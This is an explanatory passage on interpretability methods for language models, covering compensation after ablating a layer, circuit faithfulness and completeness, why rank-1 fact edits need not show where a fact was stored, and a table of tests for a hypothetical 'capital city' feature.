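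Such a gap can arise without a dedicated backup. A later layer may normally counteract the ablated one, and stop when there is nothing left to counteract. The cancelling effects that Kramár and colleagues found in neurons would look the same in this test. Normalisation can also contribute, because the model divides its state by a measure of the state's length before computing the logits. Suppose the layer and everything else each contribute 3 to the logit difference before that division, and the divisor is 2. The logit difference is then 6/2 = 3. With the layer removed, it would be 3/2 = 1.5 if the divisor stayed the same. If the removal also shortens the state so that the divisor falls to 1.6, the result is 3/1.6 ≈ 1.9, which makes up part of the loss without any other component changing its output.

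Compensation affects the two circuit measures differently. To measure faithfulness, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit, which disables any backup there. To measure completeness, they ablate the circuit and leave the backup intact. High faithfulness with poor completeness is therefore a sign that something outside the circuit can produce the same answer.

### Finding a fact and editing it

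Meng and colleagues' edits to a middle layer may be a poor test of their account of factual recall. If a fact is stored in a layer, changing that layer should change the fact, but *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, by Hase and colleagues, found that edits can also succeed in layers where tracing shows no sign of the fact. It also found that tracing results don't predict which layer is best to edit.

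Makelov and colleagues connect this with the inactive pathway. Let u be the list of neuron values that an MLP produces for "The Eiffel Tower", and W the matrix that turns them into the layer's output, Wu. Patching by an amount c along a direction v adds cWv to that output. A permanent change to the weights can add exactly the same thing:

new W = W + (c / ‖u‖²) (Wv) uᵀ

Multiplying the new matrix by u gives Wu + cWv. The added matrix has rank 1, meaning that its output depends on only one direction in its input and always lies along one direction. Meng and colleagues' edits also have rank 1. So if patching v can change the answer from "Paris" to "Rome" through an inactive pathway, an edit can too, even if the layer never stored the fact that the tower is in Paris.

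A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can control the answer, not that the model previously retrieved it there. The mismatch does not show that causal tracing is wrong either. Tracing is used to find states that carry the information when the model answers normally, while an edit can work anywhere a new signal can override the old one, and there may be many such places between the subject and the answer.

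Checking related facts would be more informative than checking only the edited sentence. If the edited model outputs "Rome" as the Eiffel Tower's city but still gives France as its country, the edit has probably changed one answer without changing the model's representation of where the tower is. Makelov and colleagues cite two studies in which edits often failed to carry over to logically related facts.

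### Testing a "capital city" feature

Imagine that researchers find a feature that is active on "The capital of France is" and label it "capital city". Each test could support a different part of that claim:

| Test | Result in favour of the label | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Read its activity on new countries and wordings | Active on questions about capitals and inactive on those about currencies | Later layers may not use it |
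| Set it to zero | The model names the country or continues with "the" instead of "Paris" | The ablation may have caused general damage |
| Copy its value from a prompt about Germany | No change | An irrelevant feature would give the same result |
| Copy its value from the capital question into one about France's currency | The answer moves towards "Paris" | The feature may promote names of capitals whatever the question |
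| Ablate other features with similar activity in the same layer | Smaller effects on "Paris" | The label may still be too broad or too narrow |
| Keep only a circuit that includes it | High faithfulness under zero ablation, falling when the feature is left out | A backup outside the circuit may do the same job |
| Ablate that whole circuit | Completeness close to 0 | The result doesn't show what this one feature contributes |

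If zeroing the feature has little effect, researchers should check whether other parts of the model compensated before they reject the label. If they found the feature by training a direction inside an MLP, accepting the label also requires checking whether the feature's measured effect comes from activating a normally inactive pathway.

A feature that passes all of these tests could still have either of two roles. It might detect that the text is about a capital, or it might make the model output one, like the separate "capital" and "say a capital" groups of features that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude. Two more prompts would help distinguish these roles. "The number of people living in the capital of France is" is about a capital but needs a number next. "She has lived in Paris, Madrid and" doesn't contain the word "capital" but could well continue with the name of one. A feature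 that detects the topic should be active at the end of the first prompt and weaker on the second, while one that promotes capitals should be weaker on the first and active at the end of the second.
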